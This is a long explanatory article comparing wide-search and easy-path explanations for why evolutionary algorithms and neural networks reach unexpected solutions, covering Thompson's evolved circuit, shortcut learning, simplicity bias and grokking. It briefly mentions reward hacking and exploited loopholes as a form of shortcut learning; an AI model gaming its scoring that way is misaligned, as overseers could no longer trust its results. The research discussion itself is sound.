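# Simplicity bias, shortcut learning and wide search: why learned systems find strange solutions

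## What are the two explanations for strange solutions?

Machine-learning systems and evolutionary algorithms often solve problems in ways their makers did not expect. An image classifier may recognise an animal by the field behind it, and an automatic design program may produce a circuit that no engineer would draw. Researchers give two explanations for why such solutions look strange. The wide-exploration explanation is that the system searches possibilities that human designers never consider. The easy-path explanation is that the system stops at the simplest or most easily reached solution that scores well. The easy-path explanation draws on research into simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions when more complex ones fit equally well.

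### An evolved circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an experiment that writers on the subject still retell. Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and output a steady five volts for one and zero for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with many small logic cells that a computer can rewire by writing new settings into a memory. The task would be trivial with a clock or with timing components outside the chip, but Thompson allowed neither. A hundred cells that each respond within a few nanoseconds had to distinguish periods about a hundred thousand times longer, which many people thought was impossible.

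He left the design to an evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one with a fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the better scorers with small random changes. His was a genetic algorithm, in which a string of symbols encodes each candidate. Here the string had 1,800 bits, which set the wiring and the logic function of every cell in a 10 × 10 corner of the chip. The run began with fifty random strings. The computer loaded each string into the real chip, fed it ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, five at each frequency, and accumulated the output voltage over each burst. If i is that total for one burst, the score was

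fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of i over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of i over the 10 kHz bursts) |

A circuit therefore scored well when its average outputs for the two tones differed greatly, in either direction. The constants k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal, and Thompson tuned them so that a circuit that only connected its input to its output would score zero. With both constants set to 1, small quirks of the measurement gave these useless circuits scores slightly above zero, and the search got stuck on them.

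Each new generation kept the fittest string unchanged. The other 49 strings came from parents selected by rank, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes each. The best of the first 50 circuits put out five volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit roughly copied its input, and by generation 1,100 its output was steady for the 1 kHz tone. It no longer behaved so neatly by generation 1,400, and the waveforms of generation 2,550 would, in Thompson's words, "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

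The finished circuit looked perfect on an oscilloscope. To find out which cells it needed, Thompson froze cells at constant values, keeping them frozen if the circuit performed no worse, until only 32 were left unfrozen. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse, in one case severely. He suggested that the cells interacted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbours, but did not settle which. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, is more definite, describing an electromagnetic coupling that "a human designer would not have considered".

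The circuit also depended on its surroundings, though less than *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* suggests when it says the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. Thompson measured perfect performance over the whole 10 °C range that the chip went through during the run. When he heated the chip beyond that range with a 60-watt bulb, or cooled it below by opening the windows on a cool evening, the output flickered to the wrong value a small fraction of the time. He also loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip. The circuit that had performed best lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance.

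Thompson argued that engineers do not arrive at such designs because nobody can design on paper with the full equations for every piece of metal and silicon. Instead, they break a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and build upwards, which rules out most of what the chip can physically do. A search algorithm that selects designs only by measured performance needs none of these restrictions, so it can explore a space of designs much of which is "beyond the scope of conventional design methods". He thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon, but he had no human design for comparison and conceded that a "genius" might prove him wrong.

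### Designs from outside the tradition

Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) make such a comparison in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*. They evolved an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission while a contractor designed one by hand. The mission needed a wide beam for a circularly polarised wave and a wide bandwidth, which are difficult to combine. The two antennas performed comparably, and three copies of the evolved design flew between March and June 2006. A design can therefore be sound even if it doesn't come from the usual methods of engineering.

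Pablo Funes put the wide-exploration explanation most plainly in *Surprise in Design*. He evolved structures out of Lego bricks, using a program that contained no expert rules for dividing a building task into smaller ones, only more basic assumptions about physics. He argued that because people invented the rules of design but not the rules of physics, the algorithm searches "in ways which are not so strongly pre-determined by our culture", which is why the results look alien.

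Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, make a similar case for machine learning in general, using 26 accounts of systems that surprised the people who built them. They write that capable systems can search spaces "too large or unintuitive for humans to explore effectively". They add that optimisation takes no account of what people intended, so the same process produces both brilliant ideas and exploited loopholes. The accounts show that surprises occur across many fields and methods, but not how common they are, because nobody collects the runs in which nothing odd happened. An account of a surprising result also doesn't show by itself that a wide search produced it.

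### The easy path

The easy-path explanation comes mostly from work on neural networks. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects the next. The network learns from examples, called training data, which usually come with the right answers. The standard training method is gradient descent, in which the computer measures the network's error on the examples, changes all the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the error, and repeats. A version called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random batch of examples at each step. No one specifies which feature the network should use, where a feature is any property of the input, such as colour or outline, that can help predict the answer.

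*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. In the paper's cow example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network can get the label right by detecting grass. More photographs from the same source will not expose the mistake, because the cows in them stand on grass too, but a photograph of a cow on a beach will. Grass is a spurious cue here, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection to it.

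The definition is part of a classification of all possible rules. Most rules do not fit the training data. Some fit it but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is overfitting. Others pass both tests but fail when conditions change, and these are the shortcuts. The intended solution works in all three cases. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: judging by shape, counting the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or going by position. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the right one. The network went by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects.

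To explain why the star-and-moon network relied on position, Geirhos and colleagues point to a principle of least effort that linguists have observed in speakers, who shorten "airplane" to "plane". What counts as effort for a speaker depends on the anatomy of the mouth and past experience of the language, while for a network it depends on the architecture (how the units connect), the training data, the measure of error and the training method. Together these make up the network's inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the same data. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every position in the picture. A convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over the picture, could not have classified the pictures by position.

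The same reasoning applies to systems that learn by trial and error. Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking, which means getting a high score from a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task, as a case of shortcut learning. The loopholes that evolutionary algorithms find also fit this description. An easy solution isn't always a bad one. If shape had been the easiest feature for the star-and-moon network to learn, the network would have learned the intended rule, and its solution would not have seemed strange.

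### What "explores widely" can mean

People who say that a system explores widely may mean that it tries many candidates, that it can express many kinds of candidate, or that it works without human preconceptions. A system can have one of these properties without the others, as the evolved circuit shows.

The search tried at most 250,000 different designs (fifty circuits over 5,000 generations), out of roughly 10^542 that a string of 1,800 bits can encode. Thompson observed that the population had already converged into a single "species" of closely related strings before fitness began to rise, and from there it moved a few bits at a time. His earlier attempts had failed because their scoring only registered whether the output was above or below a threshold. The circuit became reachable once the score rewarded successive, very small improvements. This sounds much like the easy-path explanation,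 although people most readily cite this case for the other one.

The search could express many kinds of design because the encoding permitted feedback loops anywhere, with no clock and no division into modules. Thompson's argument about conventional design applies most strongly here. However, allowing more kinds of design does not always change the result. Lohn and colleagues used two algorithms for their antenna, one that allowed the arms to branch and one that did not, and the best antennas from both performed very similarly.

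Funes had in mind the absence of human preconceptions. That absence is never complete, since a person chooses the bricks or the cells and writes the fitness function. A learner that lacks our preferences can also have strong ones of its own. The star-and-moon network had no preconception in favour of shape, but it still settled on position rather than treating the possibilities equally. The absence of human preconceptions is therefore compatible with both explanations and can't by itself show which is right.

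### Where the strangeness shows

A solution can be strange in its visible design or behaviour, in how it fails under new conditions, or in its internal workings. Funes's evolved structures included a bridge that Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, found unnerving because it had no recognisable pillars, arches, frames, stays or cables. The cow classifier's answers look normal until someone shows it a picture taken on a beach. The evolved circuit produced exactly the required output, but relied on cells that weren't wired to the rest of the circuit.

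People who attribute strange solutions to wide search tend to cite unfamiliar designs, while those who attribute them to a bias toward easy solutions tend to cite failures, so they are often explaining different things. For example, evidence that a network fails on beach scenes doesn't explain why an evolved bridge has no arches.

Surprise also depends on the observer. Ronald and Sipper describe it as a mismatch between how an observer thinks a system works and what the observer sees it do, and they note that it can fade as the observer comes to understand the link. Funes makes a similar point about aeroplanes, which at first seem incapable of flight but which we now trust with our lives. Geirhos and colleagues tell of laboratory rats that ran a maze apparently by telling fine shades of colour apart. This astonished the researchers, because rats have poor colour vision, but the rats were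 smelling the paint. The researchers had assumed that an animal that did as well as a sighted person must be doing it in the same way. This sort of strangeness reflects how far a solution is from somebody's expectations, not how much searching went into it.

The strongest claims for wide exploration are hard to defend because an engineer who does not consider a solution may still be able to understand it afterwards. A forum post, *Surprising examples of non-human optimization*, describes solutions that humans are "just not capable of conceiving". Thompson's more modest claim, that the calculations needed to design such a circuit on paper are impractical, is easier to defend.

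### What each explanation predicts

Experimenters can vary either how widely a system searches or how easy it is to reach the solution it found. They can widen the search by allowing more kinds of candidate, trying more of them or removing human constraints. If wide exploration causes strange solutions, the solutions should then grow stranger, and they should become familiar again when the experimenters confine the search to conventional designs. If the system finds strange solutions because they are easy to reach, widening the search should matter little as long as the old easy solution is still within reach and still scores well. But a larger space may contain an even easier solution. Widening the search would then make the result stranger under either explanation, so the experiment can't distinguish between them unless someone has also checked which solutions were easy.

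A sharper test is to close the easy route, for example by photographing cows on beaches or varying the position of the stars and moons. If the easy-path explanation is right, either the intended rule or the next easiest one should then replace the strange solution. The wide-exploration explanation gives no reason to expect a move towards the human solution, because many unfamiliar possibilities remain. If the system still finds a strange solution after one easy route is closed, that does not refute the easy-path explanation, because the system may have found another easy route.

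Thompson had in effect run one such test when he tuned his constants so that copying the input earned nothing. The useless circuits disappeared, and the ones that replaced them did the task but were still very odd inside. He planned a further test, in which each candidate would have to work on about ten nominally identical chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Chips of the same model differ enough to matter. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four copies of a more recent chip and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz. Testing on several chips would therefore rule out circuits that rely on the exact delays of one. If evolution under those conditions produced circuits that were robust but still unlike anything an engineer would draw, the easy path would explain the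 original circuit's fragility but not its unfamiliar structure. Wide exploration would be the obvious candidate to explain the structure.

All of this requires a way to tell which route is easy before seeing which one the system took. If "easy" only means "whichever route the system took", no result could count against the easy-path explanation.

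## What makes a solution simple or easy for a network?

Researchers have several measures of how simple or easy a solution is. Some depend only on the rule, while others also depend on the network and on how the data present a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the field lacks a general and rigorous definition of "feature", which is why earlier experimenters used partly artificial data, where features are easier to define.

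### Pieces, bits and waves

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces in the decision boundary, the line or surface at which a classifier's answer changes. A feature is simpler if its boundary needs fewer pieces to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. In the paper's artificial data, one coordinate has all the positive examples above zero and all the negative ones below, so one piece separates them. On another coordinate the two classes alternate in five bands, which takes four pieces, and in general k bands take k − 1. The count is exact, but it requires data in which an experimenter has laid out the bands, and nobody knows how many pieces it takes to separate images of cows from images of camels.

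Description length applies more widely. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. No algorithm can compute this quantity in general, so researchers use stand-ins, usually Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. A program reads a string from left to right and counts the chunks it can't copy from what it has already read.

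Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied this count to small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits records the network's output for every combination. They stress that there is nothing fundamental about Lempel-Ziv, and they compare it with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression that gives the same answers and the sensitivity of the output to changes in the input. The measures correlated but differed in which regularities they detected, and Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which one best captures the regularity of the real world. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also uses several measures to study the prior over functions, which is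 the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes a given function.

These measures can disagree widely. The rule "answer yes if an odd number of the seven inputs are on" takes one line to state, but by sensitivity it is more complex than a table of 128 random answers. Flipping any one input changes the rule's answer, whereas in the random table a flip changes the answer only half the time on average.

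Sensitivity is closely related to frequency content. Mathematicians can write a function as a sum of waves, and a function made mostly of slow waves changes gradually across its inputs. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that deep networks learn the slow waves first. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) finds that in very wide, shallow networks, the time to learn a wave grows with the square of its frequency, so a wave that oscillates ten times as fast takes about a hundred times as long. But the same paper shows that two-layer networks without bias terms, the constants that a unit adds to its inputs, cannot represent functions with odd frequencies, including some simple, slowly varying ones.

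*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) also found this preference in ordinary image classifiers, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled pictures. Changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower ones close to the examples of each class, so a single measure of complexity for the whole function can hide where that complexity lies.

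Frequency analysis is delicate to carry out on a large network. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, use total variation instead. They pick two training examples, move from one to the other in a straight line in small steps, and add up how much the network's output f changes at each step:

total variation ≈ average over pairs of |f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₃) − f(x₂)| + … + |f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₋₁)|

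One way to measure a function's complexity is to add up how much its output rises and falls. An output that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 scores 1, and one that climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 five times scores 10. Teney and colleagues found that this score correlates closely with a frequency-based measure.

### The same rule made easier to find

All of these measures describe the function that a network computes, but not how hard it is to find the relevant information in the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's availability, which is how easily a network can extract it, from its predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data.

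The experimenters use artificial data to vary a feature's availability without changing the length or accuracy of the rule for using it. Each feature starts as a single hidden number z, whose sign usually matches the class, so the rule is "go by the sign of z". They write z into an input of 100 numbers as α × w × z, where w is a fixed random direction and α is an amplification factor. Raising α strengthens the feature's signal. They can also first pass the feature through several layers of a random network, which they call nesting, and the learner then has to undo those layers to recover z. In pictures, they vary availability by changing the size of the object that carries the feature.

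Availability is harder to separate from predictivity when researchers have to measure it instead of setting it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its availability score for a shortcut increased with the shortcut's correlation with the correct label, so the score partly reflected predictivity. On Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures whose backgrounds mostly match the type of bird, the score also did not detect a second shortcut that the network learned later than the first.

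A rule can also be short to describe but slow to learn. The rule "the classes alternate at every step" is hardly longer for a thousand bands than for five. But Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradient-based training failed on periodic rules of this kind when there were many bands, and they used only five and seven bands, which networks learn quickly. "Quick to learn" can mean either that a network needs few examples or that it needs few training steps.

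### Paying for the rule and for its errors

A measure of simplicity alone doesn't determine which rule a network should learn, because the simplest rule of all is to give the same answer every time. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the missing half with a two-part code. Imagine that two people have the same stack of pictures but only one of them has the labels. To send the labels in as few bits as possible, she first sends a rule for predicting them and then the corrections that the rule needs:

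total cost = bits to state the rule + bits to correct its errors

If the rule assigns probability p to the right label, correcting that case takes −log₂ p bits. This is 0.15 bits when p is 90 per cent and 3.32 bits when p is 10 per cent. The sender sends the rule only once, but the total length of the corrections grows with every case.

Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to state and is right 90 per cent of the time. Its corrections then average 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.469 bits per case. A longer rule takes 500 bits to state and is right 99 per cent of the time, so its corrections average 0.081 bits per case.

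| Cases | Total for the shortcut (bits) | Total for the longer rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 508 |
| 1,000 | 489 | 581 |
| 1,240 | 602 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 4,710 | 1,310 |

The longer rule takes 480 more bits to state but saves 0.388 bits per case, so it gives the shorter total description after about 1,240 cases. With fewer cases, the shortcut is the better description of the data, even with its mistakes.

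If the shortcut is never wrong in training, it needs no corrections, and its total stays at 20 bits however many cases are added. More data of the same kind will never lead the network to replace it. This was true of the network that told stars from moons by position, and it is true of any classifier whose training images show cows only on grass. If one case in a thousand contradicts the shortcut, a perfect rule of 500 bits eventually matches the shortcut's total, but this takes about 42,000 cases, of which only about 42 are exceptions.

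To apply this to a real network, someone has to put a price on a rule such as "go by the shape of the digit", which nobody can write as a short program. Marty and colleagues use a method called prequential coding. They train fresh networks on larger and larger samples in which only one feature is informative, and record how badly each network predicts the next examples. The price of the rule is the total excess error before the network has learned it:

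price ≈ sum over examples of (error of the network trained so far − error of the final network)

A rule is easy for a network if the network can learn it from few examples. The number needed depends on the network, and Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on varied data reduces it, because the network has already learned part of the structure.

### Colours, digits and watermarks

They tested the theory on pictures of coloured handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into those below 5 and those 5 or above. The pictures came from two "environments" with opposite colour codes. Red went with the higher digits in one, and green did in the other. Some pictures also had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge. Each environment used a different set of watermark patterns, so a network that had memorised them could tell which colour code applied.

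In one set-up there were no watermarks, and three-quarters of the pictures came from a single environment. Colour gave the right label 75 per cent of the time, and shape always did. The two-part code predicts that a network will use colour when it has few training pictures and shape when it has many. In the other set-up the environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself, and the experimenters flipped 15 per cent of the labels, so shape was right only 85 per cent of the time. Each environment had 50 watermarks, and a network that learned all 100 could combine watermark and colour to get every label right, including the flipped ones. The two-part code predicts that the network will use shape at first and switch to the watermarks once it has enough data for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the extra length of the rule.

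Marty and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on training sets of many sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test pictures and measured the drop in accuracy. Both switches occurred at training-set sizes close to those predicted. They then varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks. When colour was less reliable, networks needed less data to switch to shape, and when there were more watermark patterns, they needed more data to switch away from shape. Across all settings, predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

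Marty and colleagues measured how easy each feature was to learn in separate training runs, then predicted which one the network would use when several were present, so "easy" does not just mean "whatever the network did". The bits measure how easily that kind of network learns a feature, not how long the rule would be in some neutral language. The networks also shifted gradually from one feature to another, whereas the theory, which considers only rules that use separate features, predicts a sudden change. The method needs so much retraining that the researchers used only small networks and simple pictures.

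The watermark result complicates the easy-path explanation. Extra data led the networks to switch from shape, which works in every environment, to a hundred memorised patterns that would be useless in a new environment. That solution is strange and fragile, but it was the hardest one available to learn. A network can therefore learn a fragile rule either because the rule is easy or because the network has enough data to learn a harder, more accurate one.

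### Addition on a circle

In these experiments, colour is an easy cue for people as well as for networks. In modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, what is easy for a person differs from what is easy for a network. With a modulus of 113, counting starts again from zero at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A person adds the numbers and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small sets of artificial problems. Some networks fitted the training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones, then got the new ones right too after much more training. The researchers called this grokking. Networks trained on smaller datasets needed more training before they got new examples right.

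To find out what such a network had learned, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon fitted those pairs, but accuracy on the rest stayed low until around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then rose to nearly 100 per cent. When they took the finished network apart, they found a method based on trigonometry:

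1. The network turns each number a into a point on a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the point as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. It combines the two points into the point for the sum, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
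4. It repeats this at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

A single frequency would not separate the right answer well from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 steps of a 113-step circle is almost a full turn. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

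Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening in the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions clearly worse, while keeping only the components at those frequencies improved the predictions. This is strong evidence that the network relied on this method and that the rest was residue.

The method suits the information the network receives, though it seems roundabout to a person. Each number arrives as a separate symbol, with no digits to add in columns and no indication that 5 comes after 4. On a circle, the restart at 113 needs no separate step. Once learned, the method also needs smaller weights than a memorised table of answers.

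The network's mistakes are also unlike those of a child learning to add. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out what a two-layer network computes when its units divide up the frequencies evenly. For x + y, such a network produces its largest output for the right answer, but it also raises the outputs for 2x and 2y, each by half as much. For 3 + 5, it therefore raises the outputs for 6 and 10 as well as 8. The final answer is still right only because the output for 8 is higher.

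He and colleagues describe how a network can arrive at an alien method like this without exploring widely or comparing different ways of adding. A unit's random starting weights already contain a little of every frequency. During training all the frequencies grow at once, and the one that starts out largest and best aligned between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights soon outgrows the others. The starting weights therefore determine which frequency each unit ends up with.

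Networks of other designs learn related solutions. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found a small set of frequencies in networks that read their inputs one after another. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) observes that this use of trigonometry is specific to modular addition.

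### Why the general rule arrives late

Writing out the answers to the roughly 3,800 training pairs takes about 26,000 bits, while the rule for modular addition fits on one line. The network still learned the answers before the rule. Memorising them took few training steps but was useless for new pairs.

Nanda and colleagues could follow the changeover because they knew which frequencies to look for. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. The trigonometric circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, but accuracy on new pairs barely moved. It jumped only in the last phase, up to epoch 14,000, when the network lost the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit. Nanda and colleagues attribute both later phases to weight decay, a training setting that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. Once the network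 fits the training pairs, weight decay favours whichever solution fits them with smaller weights. In their experiments, networks without weight decay or a similar restraint never generalised, and with enough training data the delay disappeared.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) gives a related account based on the overall size of the weights. Plotted against that size, the error on training data is typically L-shaped and the error on new data U-shaped. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data while still far from the middle range where it would generalise, and it may take a long time to reach that range. Using this account, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes a formula for the length of the delay based on the size of the weights.

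Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and other standard statistical models, and induced it by adding input dimensions that contained spurious information. They suggest that it may occur in any model where both error and complexity guide the search. The two-part code combines the same two quantities, but it compares solutions by their total length and doesn't predict which one training reaches first.

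But weight size can't be the whole explanation. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a training method that largely removes the delay without explicitly limiting the weights, and concludes that nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reviews work in which researchers sped up grokking more than fiftyfold by amplifying the slowly changing part of the weight updates. Teney and colleagues eliminated the delay by changing the activation function, the curve that converts each unit's combined input into its output.

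*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) analyses the delay in grokking by comparing the time a network needs to memorise with the time it needs to generalise. The range of network sizes that reliably grok shrinks as the modulus grows, and at moduli of 193, 197 and 199 no size tested produced a delay in all ten runs. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simpler setting in which grokking occurs without weight decay. In that setting, a model can have nearly the right weight on the useful feature and still fail on new cases because what it learned from irrelevant features interferes. Fitting the training data, learning the useful feature and doing well on new data are separate events, and two networks may have similar accuracy curves for different reasons. A late jump in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has just discovered a simpler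 rule.

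## Do networks ignore a harder feature when an easier one works?

In controlled experiments, networks often ignore a harder feature when an easier one works, sometimes completely, and even when the harder feature is more reliable. Experimenters build data in which two or more features can each be used to predict the answer, train a network on it, and find out which feature the network used.

### One cut or many bands

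In the artificial data of Shah and colleagues, each example consisted of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to label every example correctly. The first was a simple feature, where a single cut separates the labels. The other 49 were complex features, where the labels alternate across five bands. Before training, the researchers rotated the data at random, which spread each feature over all the network's inputs.

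They tested which features a trained network relied on by shuffling feature values among the test examples, as Marty and colleagues also did. They scored how well the network's outputs ranked one class above the other, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the simple feature and stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all 49 complex ones. Shuffling the complex features also barely changed the raw outputs, so those features had not even made the network more confident. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way.

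The networks had enough data and capacity to learn the bands. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100 per cent accuracy with the complex ones. In another test, they gave a network with 2,000 hidden units one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and it still used only the simple one. A system that can express many kinds of solution "explores widely" in one sense, but here that ability did not change the solution the network reached.

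The same thing happened with pictures. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset above a photograph from CIFAR-10, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pairs by the digit alone, and swapping the vehicles had no effect. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, got 95.4 per cent right when it was trained on the vehicles alone.

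In the most surprising experiment, the simple feature was also less predictive than the complex ones. The researchers drew the simple feature's value at random from a narrow band around zero for 10 per cent of the examples, so a classifier using that feature alone could get at most 95 per cent right. The complex features, now with seven bands each, still predicted the label perfectly. The networks got 94 to 95 per cent of new examples right, and randomising the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not help.

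On the training examples, however, these networks scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent, which is more than the simple feature can explain. Since the complex features had no effect on new examples, the networks had probably memorised many of the leftover cases. If so, memorising exceptions to a simple rule was easier for them than learning a perfect rule with seven bands.

### Colour, size, shape and orientation

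In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) used more familiar features than bands on a number line, adapting a card-sorting test from neuroscience. In their training pictures of simple figures, colour, size, shape and orientation all changed together, so each cue predicted the label perfectly. In the test pictures, the cues matched different labels. A small blue triangle, for example, might have the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, so the network's answer showed which cue it had learned.

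Three different kinds of network relied mainly on colour, in ten runs each from different random starting weights. Two of them had 33.3 per cent accuracy on the other cues, which is chance with three classes. The third, a convolutional network called ResNet20, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the set of useful cues, the networks relied on size instead.

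The researchers measured each cue's difficulty by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn to label pictures by that cue with under 1 per cent error. Colour took about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 weights could not fully learn orientation. The networks preferred the cues in the same order, with the easiest first. Four cues are not many, but the agreement supports the easy-path explanation because the researchers measured difficulty and preference in different training runs.

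Scimeca and colleagues also trained networks to use shape, size or orientation, changed their weights by varying amounts, and retrained them on the ambiguous pictures. These networks switched to colour when the changes were large enough, whereas networks that began with colour kept using it even after large changes.

When ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well in photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. None of the three fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so the networks were probably also using some cue that nobody had labelled.

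### Reliability against ease

Hermann and colleagues put two hidden numbers into each artificial example so they could vary reliability and ease separately. The sign of the "core" number gave the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The sign of the other number, the potential shortcut, was right 50 to 90 per cent of the time, and the researchers amplified that number to make it easier to use.

Two imperfect clues are better than one, so a sensible classifier should make some use of the shortcut here. The researchers therefore compared each network with the best linear classifier for the same data:

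shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best classifier's reliance on it

Reliance measures how much more closely a network's answers follow the sign of the shortcut than the sign of the core number. When the two were equally reliable, networks relied more on whichever was more amplified. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less reliable. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

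The researchers then turned the two numbers into pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours showed the hidden values. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even if it was the less reliable guide.

This may help explain why networks often classify objects by the background, which usually fills more of a picture than the object does. On versions of Waterbirds in which the bird indicated the class 99 per cent of the time, networks used the background more than its reliability justified. Enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of background or removing the background's colour made networks more accurate on pictures where the bird and background disagreed. These changes made the background harder to use without changing how often it matched the label in training.

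### Why training favours the easy feature

A model with only two weights shows how gradient descent produces this preference. Suppose two features always point to the right answer but one is ten times larger than the other. Let y be the right answer, either +1 or −1. The strong feature equals y × s₁ and the weak one y × s₂, with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.1. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Measured in the direction of the right answer, its output is

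f = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂

A positive f is a correct answer, and a larger f is a more confident one. Classifiers usually learn by reducing an error called cross-entropy, which in this case is log(1 + e^(−f)). Gradient descent in very small steps then changes each weight at the rate

rate of change of wᵢ = sᵢ × 1/(1 + e^f)

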